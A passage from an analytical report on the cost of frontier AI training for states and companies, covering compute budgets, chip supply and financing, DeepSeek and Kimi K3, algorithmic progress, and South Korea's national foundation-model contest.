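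The guide does produce a sensible estimate for Anthropic. A tenth of $13 billion is $1.3 billion a year for final runs, which buys about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at $2 per chip-hour and 35 per cent utilisation. That is close to the highest estimate now in Epoch AI's database, which according to Our World in Data is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 and well ahead of Grok 4.

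### A state with $500 million a year

Suppose a government sets aside $500 million a year for development compute, slightly more than Anthropic's whole compute bill in 2023. If 10 to 23 per cent of that, or $50 million to $115 million, goes to final runs, it can buy 25 million to 57.5 million H100-hours at $2 each. That is roughly 3 to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 35 per cent utilisation, all of which has to go into one model.

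This is 7 to 16 times less than Grok 4 and 13 to 30 times less than GPT-6 Astra. But the lower end still exceeds the estimate above for Mistral Large 4, and the upper end matches Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5. A laboratory with this budget could hope to train something like a leading model of mid-2025 if its engineers were as good as OpenAI's. If they reached only 15 per cent utilisation, the same money would buy 1.3 to 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The result is about the same if half of the operations go to reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilisation.

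The same calculation in reverse gives the budget a state would need to match the leading developers. One run a year at Grok 4's scale costs $0.8 billion and implies a development budget of $3.5 billion to $8 billion. At GPT-6 Astra's scale, the run costs about $1.5 billion and the budget is $7 billion to $15 billion, a range that includes Anthropic's current rate of spending. A state could spend less if it copied the leaders' methods and skipped many of the experiments. If it spent half of its $500 million on the final run, it could afford 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a third of Grok 4's total.

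If a state kept its budget level, its gap with the leaders would grow about 3.4-fold a year, the rate at which frontier training compute is outgrowing improvements in chips. A state that starts 7 to 16 times behind would be 24 to 54 times behind a year later. Better algorithms would keep improving its models, but the leaders would have them too.

### What money cannot buy quickly

A state can rent about 28,500 H100s for a year with $500 million. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Anthropic 1.2 million. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American developers Epoch tracks, had about 600,000. Supply is growing more slowly than the leaders' demand. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since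 2024. The largest buyers have also started to reserve capacity for the end of the decade. A newcomer can probably find tens of thousands of chips at short notice, but to get hundreds of thousands it would have to outbid companies that ordered years ago.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, investors and customers, but they also compete with it, and Anthropic warns in the filing that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". A foreign government would be a less valuable customer than Anthropic and would have even less reason to expect preferential treatment.

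A state may also need American permission to buy advanced AI chips. The United States has required licences for exporting them to China since 2022, and in 2023 it extended the requirement to many other countries, including the Gulf states. It has revised the rules several times since. They cover chips made in Taiwan with American technology, so a buyer cannot avoid them by ordering from elsewhere. Close allies have mostly bought freely, but a national programme has to plan for several generations of chips, and a country that needs no licence this year may need one for its next cluster and be unable to get it.

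Many countries could power a first attempt from an existing industrial site, because the chips that $500 million rents would draw roughly 20 to 40 megawatts, depending on their age. The next steps up are harder to power. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces where much of the money went. Five data centres, ranging from 168 to 430 megawatts, will supply 1.43 gigawatts for computing equipment. The companies building them have borrowed $15.2 billion. Lenders committed another $34.5 billion for the chips, Google-designed TPUs that need more than a gigawatt.

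Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack, which leases the buildings, used several developers because each already had something scarce, such as a large grid connection, permits or electrical equipment on order. This let them build the five sites in parallel. The chips still arrive in about 16 stages over more than a year. Even with the finance arranged and experienced builders at work, the lenders expect to have paid out only $24 billion of the $34.5 billion for chips by summer 2027, about 20 months after the announcement, with the rest to follow as more chips arrive. A government that had to plan new power lines first would take longer, although, unlike Anthropic, it can change its own planning law.

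Staff add substantially to the cost. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on development compute in the first nine months of 2025, while Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in six months, according to Epoch AI. At the same ratios, a laboratory with $500 million of compute would spend another $170 million to $200 million a year on staff. Western salaries would probably raise that figure.

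Experience is harder to get than the money for salaries. Many decisions in a large training run depend on having seen earlier runs go wrong. For example, engineers must judge whether a sudden jump in the error will pass or ruin the model, and whether a result from a small experiment will hold at a thousand times the scale. Few people outside the leading companies have made such decisions with a hundred thousand chips running. A state can hire some experienced people and let the rest of its staff learn on successively larger runs, but each run takes months.

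Very large clusters also break often. During training, each chip holds part of the model or works on part of the data, and the chips exchange results at every step, so if one fails, the rest have to wait. Engineers therefore regularly save copies of the model's state, called checkpoints. After a failure, they replace the faulty part and restart from the last checkpoint, losing the work done since. Meta published unusually detailed figures for the largest Llama 3 model, which it trained in 2024 on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, mostly from faulty hardware. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour, so it would make little progress if engineers saved checkpoints only once an hour.

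Meta's engineers automated most of the recovery and kept the run productive more than 90 per cent of the time. Utilisation was around 40 per cent because the network also limits performance. As a cluster grows, its chips spend more of each step exchanging data, and one slow link can delay all of them. Engineers have to divide the model among the chips so that the heaviest traffic uses the fastest connections, and redo much of that work for each new type of chip. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and says the software that assigns work to them took "years of significant investment" to build. A new laboratory could start with open-source tools and a single type of chip, which is simpler but ties it to one supplier.

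### Revenue, debt and taxes

In 2023 Anthropic spent more than ten dollars on compute for every dollar it earned, so its growth was funded by investors who expected customers later. According to Parekh, by June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Investors provided most of that funding in the first half of 2026, when they could see the revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August.

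Expected revenue also lets a developer use chips without paying for them up front. In the $34.5 billion TPU deal, Anthropic promises to lease the equipment for five years. A company created for the purpose borrows the money from investors, buys the equipment and repays the investors from Anthropic's lease payments. Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, guarantees most of the repayment on $30 billion of the debt. Investors accepted 5.75 per cent interest on most of the guaranteed debt and demanded 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. Part of the difference arises because the unguaranteed lenders are repaid last.

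Epoch AI points out that lenders arranged much of this finance before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026, and concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Broadcom and its financial partners want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts of equipment by 2028. A better model brings in customers, their payments support more borrowing, and the borrowed money buys the chips to train and serve the next model.

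A rich state can borrow more cheaply than Anthropic and needs no guarantee from Broadcom. It could also find $13 billion, Anthropic's current annual rate of spending on development compute, which is about 0.4 per cent of France's national income. But if the bill quadrupled each year, as Anthropic's has, it would reach 1.6 per cent of national income after one year and more than 6 per cent after two. Unless its model wins paying customers against Claude and ChatGPT, a national laboratory has no commercial revenue to offset this, and the state has to cover the whole increase through taxes, borrowing or cuts elsewhere. A laboratory that serves only ministries and universities may be very useful, but at that rate its bill would still grow faster than any tax base.

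The companies' way of paying for growth is also fragile. Anthropic owes much of its $475 billion for cloud computing regardless of how much its customers use. Most customers pay by usage and can leave with limited or no notice, and in June the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue remaining, according to Kahn. If demand falls short, Anthropic's shareholders and lenders will take the first losses. A state that had matched Anthropic's spending would pass the same losses on to taxpayers, while one that had waited could buy the surplus chips at a discount.

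## DeepSeek, Kimi and the cost of following the frontier

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that performed about as well as leading closed models such as GPT-4o. DeepSeek put the cost of training it at $5.6 million. The best-known objection to the argument from cost is that if a company short of good chips could do this for $5.6 million, almost any government could afford to try.

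### What the $5.6 million paid for

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out the sum. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, the restricted version of the H100. Another 119,000 hours went on teaching the model to handle long documents, and 5,000 on post-training. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

These numbers fit the usual formula for training compute, though some commentators doubted them. The model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training therefore took about 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To do that in the reported hours, the chips had to run at 35 per cent of their 16-bit peak, which is ordinary. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general scaling formulas to the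 model and gets 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported.

Most of the saving came from using few parameters at a time. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse but took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3, on better chips. Llama is a dense model, meaning it uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, eleven times the 37 billion that DeepSeek-V3 uses. Meta trained on a similar amount of text, so the number of active parameters accounts for nearly the whole difference.

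The rest of DeepSeek's engineering kept this sparse design from wasting the H800s. The experts in a sparse model sit on different chips, which must constantly send each other data, and the H800's links are slow. DeepSeek's engineers found that the chips would need about as much time for communication as for computation. They wrote a scheduling program, DualPipe, that lets a chip work on some data while other data is in transit. They also restricted each token to experts on at most four of the cluster's eight-chip servers. They ran most of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, which is faster and, in trials on smaller models, changed the training error by less than 0.25 per cent.

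DeepSeek states that the $5.6 million excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one component of a model to find out what it contributed.) Because the figure is only V3's chip-hours multiplied by rent, it also excludes salaries, the cost of collecting and filtering text, and the cost of DeepSeek's other models. The company had already tested the main features of V3's design in DeepSeek-V2, and it distilled much of V3's reasoning ability from one of its R1 models, which helps explain why post-training cost only $10,000.

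If DeepSeek's final training runs took up the same share of development compute as those at the companies Denain and Wu studied (10 to 23 per cent), the chip time used to develop V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. That would still be a small sum for a government. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

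### Why followers pay less

A company at the frontier must test many plausible ideas at scale to find out which work. Denain and Wu point out that a follower can read papers, pick up rumours and study how leading models behave. Sometimes it helps just to know that something is possible. The follower also buys its computing later. At the current rate of improvement in chips, the same training run costs about a third less after a year, even with no change in method.

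Laboratories following the frontier now publish much that other followers can use. When Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, it also published a technical report and some of the software behind the training. The software includes a communication library for very sparse models, fast code for K3's attention mechanism and a system for running reinforcement learning tasks in bulk, according to Moonshot's announcement in *Kimi K3开放日*, from the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻. A laboratory that starts today can download the kind of tools that DeepSeek's engineers had to write themselves in 2024.

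Distillation saves more, though it depends on somebody else's model. The follower sends many prompts to a stronger "teacher" model, records the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model to reproduce the rest. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities while using 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude in a distillation campaign, more than either DeepSeek or Moonshot did.

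At 5,000 tokens each, thirteen million exchanges would come to 65 billion tokens, under half a per cent of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training data. A follower can use them to train a model to reason through problems or work as an agent, but it needs a good base model first. It is also unclear how much of the Chinese developers' progress comes from copying. Denain and Wu expected followers to skip experiments and so put a larger share of their compute into final runs, which is true of MiniMax but not of Z.ai.

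### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Researchers usually measure this by tracking how much training compute a given level of performance requires from one year to the next. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the standard estimate in 2024, using 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their estimate as a halving of the compute requirement every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of 2.7 a year.

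Their data stop before the first reasoning models, and later estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10 times a year, including post-training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* takes, for each level of capability, the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to them. It then averages the slopes using subjective weights. *The Closing Window* (2026), on governments' ability to restrain AI, cites published estimates from 3 to 60 times a year.

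These rates lead to very different costs. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, typical of recent frontier models, costs about $160 million at the prices used for Grok 4. The table shows what the same capability would cost later at each rate if chips also keep improving by 49 per cent a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of Epoch AI's interval) | $54 million | $18 million |
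| 2.7 times (the 2024 estimate) | $40 million | $10 million |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | $11 million | $0.7 million |
| 60 times (MIRI) | $1.8 million | $20,000 |

The bottom right figure is hard to believe. Many such estimates come from lines fitted to only a handful of models, and one of them was 30,000 times a year. Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes cheap models look closer to expensive ones than they are in practice. Epoch AI's author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thinks a fall of several times a year is likely, because different methods all suggest one.

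The price of using a model has fallen faster still, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year for a fixed level of performance, depending on the benchmark. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes much of this to better hardware, pricing decisions and extra training that makes a model cheaper to run. Excluding hardware gains, better algorithms account for a fall by a factor of about 3.2 a year for open-weight models, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

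A small laboratory may not get the full benefit of any of these rates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the largest improvements help more at larger scales. In its experiments, the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM network at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives a total gain over the LSTM of more than 20,000 times, though the exact figure is unreliable because it lies five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. If the pattern holds, part of what looks like progress over time came from the leaders' growing budgets, and a laboratory whose budget stays small will benefit less.

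Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested how much an outsider can gain from public work. They trained small models on each combination of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better model design cut it 3.7-fold. Together, that is a gain of about 44-fold over six years, or only 1.9 times a year. Their runs stopped at 10¹⁹ FLOP and left out post-training and synthetic data. Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, and that the main value of newer designs was to make very large runs possible. Even so, a state that plans to rely on public recipes would be wise to budget for a yearly gain closer to two- or threefold than to tenfold.

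### What Moonshot achieved with Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is the best evidence of what a follower could achieve in the summer of 2026. It has 2.8 trillion total parameters, about 104 billion of which are active for each token. Moonshot's Kimi launch post puts K3's scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, meaning that K2's methods would need about 2.5 times as much compute to reach the same performance. K2 came out in July 2025, so this is roughly a year's progress, close to the 2024 estimate.

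Nobody outside Moonshot can calculate what K3 cost. The company has not disclosed its chips, training tokens or chip-hours, according to 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer on the model's pre-training. The article supposes that Moonshot has thousands of H100-generation chips and no large supply of Nvidia's newer GB200 racks. If Moonshot used 240 tokens per active parameter, the ratio Nesov suggests for a model about this sparse, it trained K3 on 25 trillion tokens with 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a sixtieth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $25 million at 35 per cent utilisation and $58 million at 15 per cent, before reinforcement learning. These guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

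Moonshot acknowledged at the launch that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. A week later, the British and American government institutes that test AI models, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which evaluated K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In the other, they had to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

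| Result | GLM-5.2 (best open-weight model of June 2026) | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on browser flaws | 24% | 32% | significantly higher |
| Flaws turned into full control of the program | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | not given | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

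K3 was clearly the strongest open-weight model at these tasks, but it was clearly not a frontier model. The institutes call their findings preliminary. They ran few tests, and they switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. That would make sense, because a follower can't learn to write exploits by copying a closed model that refuses to write them. It would also mean that followers are weakest in the capabilities that governments care about most. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that in May Anthropic's Dario Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. It presents K3's arrival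 ten weeks later as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But K3 rivalled the American models on other benchmarks, and the institutes found it well behind in cyberattacks, the area Amodei was talking about.

Results elsewhere vary just as much. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, reports a test in which models search mathematical papers for known errors. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4 per cent of them, compared with 51.5 per cent for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, and 48.8 per cent for Kimi K3. Six open-weight models together found fewer distinct errors than GPT-6 Astra alone. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) reports a smaller gap in the more routine job of turning reports about cyberattacks into rules for detecting them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the top open-weight score is within 0.04 of the top closed score at every stage, and Mistral Large 4 shares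 a perfect score at one of them.

Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months, but that average hides all this variation. The gap in points on Epoch's capability index was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead, and the others then work out what it did and close the gap. A comparison made just after a jump will look much worse for the followers than one made a year later. Roughly, open-weight models are several months behind overall, perhaps more than a year behind on some hard tasks, and about level on many ordinary ones.

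### Whether a smaller country could do the same

A government could afford to follow the frontier with $500 million a year for development compute, which would pay for several runs at the guessed price of K3 and the experiments around them. MiniMax and Z.ai each spend less than half of that. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls companies like these "compute-poor" and notes that Anthropic, a leader, spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the two of them combined.

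The people are harder to find. Chinese developers recruit from one of the largest pools of engineers in the world, and at least five companies there train large models, so experienced staff can move between them and bring what they know with them. DeepSeek's low cost depended on programmers who could rewrite a cluster's communication software for one particular chip, and on having built V2 first. Kimi K3 likewise followed K2 and K2.5. A country with one national laboratory would lose much of its experience if a few people left.

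Chinese developers also have better access to capital and customers. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which could pay for the early work. MiniMax and Z.ai have sold shares in Hong Kong. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their models in mainland China, so domestic companies have a very large market without their strongest competitors. A national model in Portugal or Chile would compete with Claude, ChatGPT and K3 from the first day.

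Distillation would be a weak foundation for a state programme. The developer of a closed model can ban accounts that send suspicious numbers of prompts, check who its customers are, and hide the reasoning that makes the model's answers so useful for training. Its terms of service usually forbid using the answers to build a competing model. A private company may risk breaking those terms, but a public laboratory could hardly open accounts under false names. The laboratory could also lose access for political reasons, as foreign users of Anthropic's best models did in June 2026.

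The laboratory could instead distil from K3 or another open-weight model, where the licence allows it, and nobody could withdraw a copy it had already downloaded. But its own model would inherit many of that model's weaknesses, and it would come out some months after a model that was already months behind the frontier.

A more basic difficulty is that the state could simply run K3. The weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16-bit precision, so about 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold them, though a usable service needs somewhat more. Training an equivalent model would take thousands of chips and a team that has done it before. The state would then control the training data and have people who understand how such models work. It would also be better prepared if Moonshot and DeepSeek ever stopped publishing, which is a real risk for anyone who treats open-weight models as insurance.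 These benefits belong to *R*, the value that remains even if the attempt falls short of the frontier. They may well justify a programme costing tens of millions of dollars a year, but the state should not promise users a better model than the ones they can already download.

### If the leaders are speeding up

All of this assumes that the followers' delay costs them about as much as it did in the past. In November 2026 OpenAI published data that cast doubt on that assumption. In Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist disclosed how well its base models predict text. The measure is the pre-training loss, also called log-perplexity:

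loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. A lower loss means better prediction. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

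Suppose a follower stays seven months behind OpenAI, the average Chinese lag behind the American frontier since 2023. At the old rate, its loss would be 0.013 higher than OpenAI's. At the new rate, the same delay would make its loss 0.091 higher, a gap seven times as large. OpenAI would have needed about four years to reduce its loss by that much at the old rate.

scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes how long ago the leaders were where the follower is now from how long the follower will need to get to where the leaders are. Published lags almost always measure the former. When the leaders speed up and the follower does not, the latter can become much longer before the published lag shows it.

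The data may also explain why following went so well until recently. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, apart from the very large GPT-4.5, OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Nearly all of its progress came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. For example, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek and Moonshot were therefore catching up with a company whose base models had barely improved, and whose advances in post-training left traces in outputs that anyone could buy. Improvements in pre-training are harder to copy from outputs. Pachocki accepts that the loss figures show competitors more clearly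 where OpenAI stands, but competitors cannot tell from them how OpenAI got there.

The acceleration may be less dramatic than it looks. OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. The loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes Anthropic's own curve.

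gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had. If so, the steep line partly reflects a backlog and should flatten once OpenAI has worked through it. Other developers may already know many of the same methods, which would help followers with enough chips to use them, though most do not have enough.

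According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of new training methods could arrive as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. The companies with the strongest internal models would find these methods first and have little reason to publish them. A follower could still reach any given level of capability more cheaply each year, but it would have to rediscover more of the methods itself and would end up further behind the best models.

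Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models lag the frontier by four months on average predates GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show whether that lag still holds. If it does, an open-weight model should match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, around January 2027.

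## South Korea's attempt to match the frontier

DeepSeek and Moonshot closed much of the gap with the frontier as private companies in a very large home market. South Korea has tried to close it through a state-run contest between domestic developers. The contest has produced several respectable models but none at the frontier, and by September 2026 the government was questioning the contest's design. The government now plans to put more than twenty times as much public money into a separate attempt.

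### A contest with eliminations

The government launched its national AI foundation model project in June 2025, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt to particular uses. The government aimed to build a Korean language model that performed at least 95 per cent as well as the world's leading models.

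The Ministry of Science and ICT picked five teams, each led by one company: LG AI Research, the mobile operator SK Telecom, the startup Upstage, the internet company Naver's subsidiary Naver Cloud, and NC AI, which grew out of a games developer. The state supplies chips and helps with data and staff. After each evaluation, the ministry drops the weakest teams and gives the remaining teams more chips. It aims to end up with two. It eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026, then added another startup, Motif Technologies, to fill a vacant place.

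Each team had about 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the first half of 2026, and the ministry promised the remaining teams about 1,000 each for the second half. A team that used all 768 chips to train one model for six months without a break, at 35 per cent utilisation, could perform about 10²⁵ operations. That is half the estimate for Mistral Large 4 and a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A real team would also need most of that time for experiments. SK Telecom or LG can add their own chips, but a startup depends much more on the state.

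The government had put about 200 billion won ($150 million) into the project by September 2026, according to 헤럴드경제's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026). MiniMax alone spent about that much on development compute in twelve months, so the project was cheap by the standards of the companies it was meant to catch up with.

### The August evaluation and the Motif dispute

Four teams entered the second evaluation, which the ministry concluded in August 2026. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user trials for 25. The benchmark score combined tests by a government agency with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that merges results from many tests into one number. In the user trials, professional AI users awarded up to 15 points and members of the public up to 10. 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, give the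 full results:

| Team | Model | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | Motif 3 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif's model had the best benchmark score, but the ministry dropped Motif because of its user trial results. On benchmarks and expert reviews alone, Motif would have come second, a tenth of a point behind Upstage, and LG AI Research would have been eliminated instead.

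At first the ministry announced only the names of the three survivors. Two days later it published the top score in each category, and a week after that it released the remaining scores, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. It said it had worked out the criteria with the teams over several meetings and that none had objected to the final version. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, praised Motif's technology but said its model had done somewhat worse on usability and applicability (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

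The project's own target was performance close to the world's best, but the ministry eliminated the team that had come nearest to it on the international index. The choice was reasonable in one respect, since a public programme should care whether people find the result useful. But the scoring also helped companies that already had customers. Reviewers gave SK Telecom credit for its large commercial deployments and Upstage for its work with the internet portal Daum, which a young company could hardly match within a few months. Even the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in August that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards".

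### How close the models came

Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. According to the ministry, that put it tenth in the world and made it the best model from outside the United States and China. (Mistral Large 4 came out two months later.) All four Korean models scored above 31.

Motif 3's score of 47 would be 95 per cent of the leader's only if the leader had scored no more than about 49.5. All nine models ahead of Motif 3 would then have had to score within two and a half points of it. That is very unlikely, because those nine presumably included the best American models, which were ahead even of Kimi K3. Motif 3 may well have reached 95 per cent of the scores of the models just above it in the ranking, but almost certainly not of the leaders the target referred to.

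SK Telecom's A.X K2, the overall winner, was further away. It has 688 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as Kimi K3. The ministry didn't publish A.X K2's index score with the results, but the points allow a rough estimate. Motif earned 11.9 points for a score of 47. SK Telecom's 22.2 benchmark points included 13.4 from the government agency's tests, which leaves 8.8 for the index. If the ministry awarded points in proportion to the index, A.X K2 scored about 35, or 74 per cent of Motif 3's score. It therefore missed the target against every model in the top ten.

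A percentage of an index score is a poor measure of capability. The last few points usually come from the hardest tasks, so a model at 95 per cent of the leader's score may still fail at most of what makes the leader valuable. The target also moves whenever a leading company releases a new model. Ryu said in August that the gap between the Korean models and the best in the world had narrowed since the first evaluation, which may be true but is less than the project promised.

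### Why the government changed its approach

The contest divided the chips among four teams. In the first half of 2026 the teams had about 3,000 B200s in total, nearly as many chips as Mistral used to train Large 4, but no team could use more than a quarter of them. Ryu told reporters in October that the ministry had asked companies and experts whether it could close the gap by adding chips while still sharing out resources. They agreed that the ministry would have to concentrate its resources, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*.

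Giving one team all the chips would only have quadrupled its computing power, but training GPT-6 Astra took about a hundred times as much computation as a single team could have done in half a year. Ryu therefore said that investment had to move to a completely different scale.

Bae defended the original design in a Facebook post in late September, explaining that the government had few chips to hand out when it planned the project. With so few chips, picking winners by elimination made some sense. It also kept several groups of engineers working on large models and spared officials from choosing one company before they had seen any results. The independent lawmaker Han Dong-hoon criticized the government's explanation that American and Chinese models had kept advancing. He wrote that they were already advancing when the project began and that "what was lacking was our strategy."

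Bae also argued for aiming higher because the gap between countries with and without frontier AI could become far wider than it is now. This argument concerns *F*, the value of reaching the frontier, and would justify a large sum if the programme had a fair chance of getting there. But the ministry does not expect to match the American leaders, and Ryu called competing with them on equal terms unrealistic. He said South Korea could aim for a model comparable to China's best with about 5 trillion won of public money and a corresponding private investment.

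### The frontier programme

The government began planning the new programme before the dispute over the contest became public. The ministry's 2027 budget proposal, which the cabinet approved on 1 September, includes 3.85 trillion won ($2.9 billion) for 10,000 chips of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, the successor to the B200's. It also includes 800 billion won ($600 million) for about a trillion tokens of high-quality data, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The two items make up nearly all of the 4.7 trillion won the state intends to invest.

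Bae told parliament in October that the ministry had first considered giving the frontier work to the contest's two winners. He feared accusations of favouritism, because each company in the contest gets about 1,000 chips and the new programme would provide 10,000 or more. The ministry decided to hold a separate open competition and to buy a stake in the recipient instead of paying a grant, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*. Because this is an investment, the state-owned Korea Development Bank has to vet it. In late October Bae had not yet decided whether to set up a special purpose company, a firm created only for this project.

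The opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha objected to the structure, which he described as a company with 16 trillion won of capital, 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from private investors. He warned that it could give one group a monopoly and put pressure on businesses to contribute. He also complained that the ministry would not hand over its planning documents. Bae answered that it had submitted every official record but had kept no minutes of some discussions.

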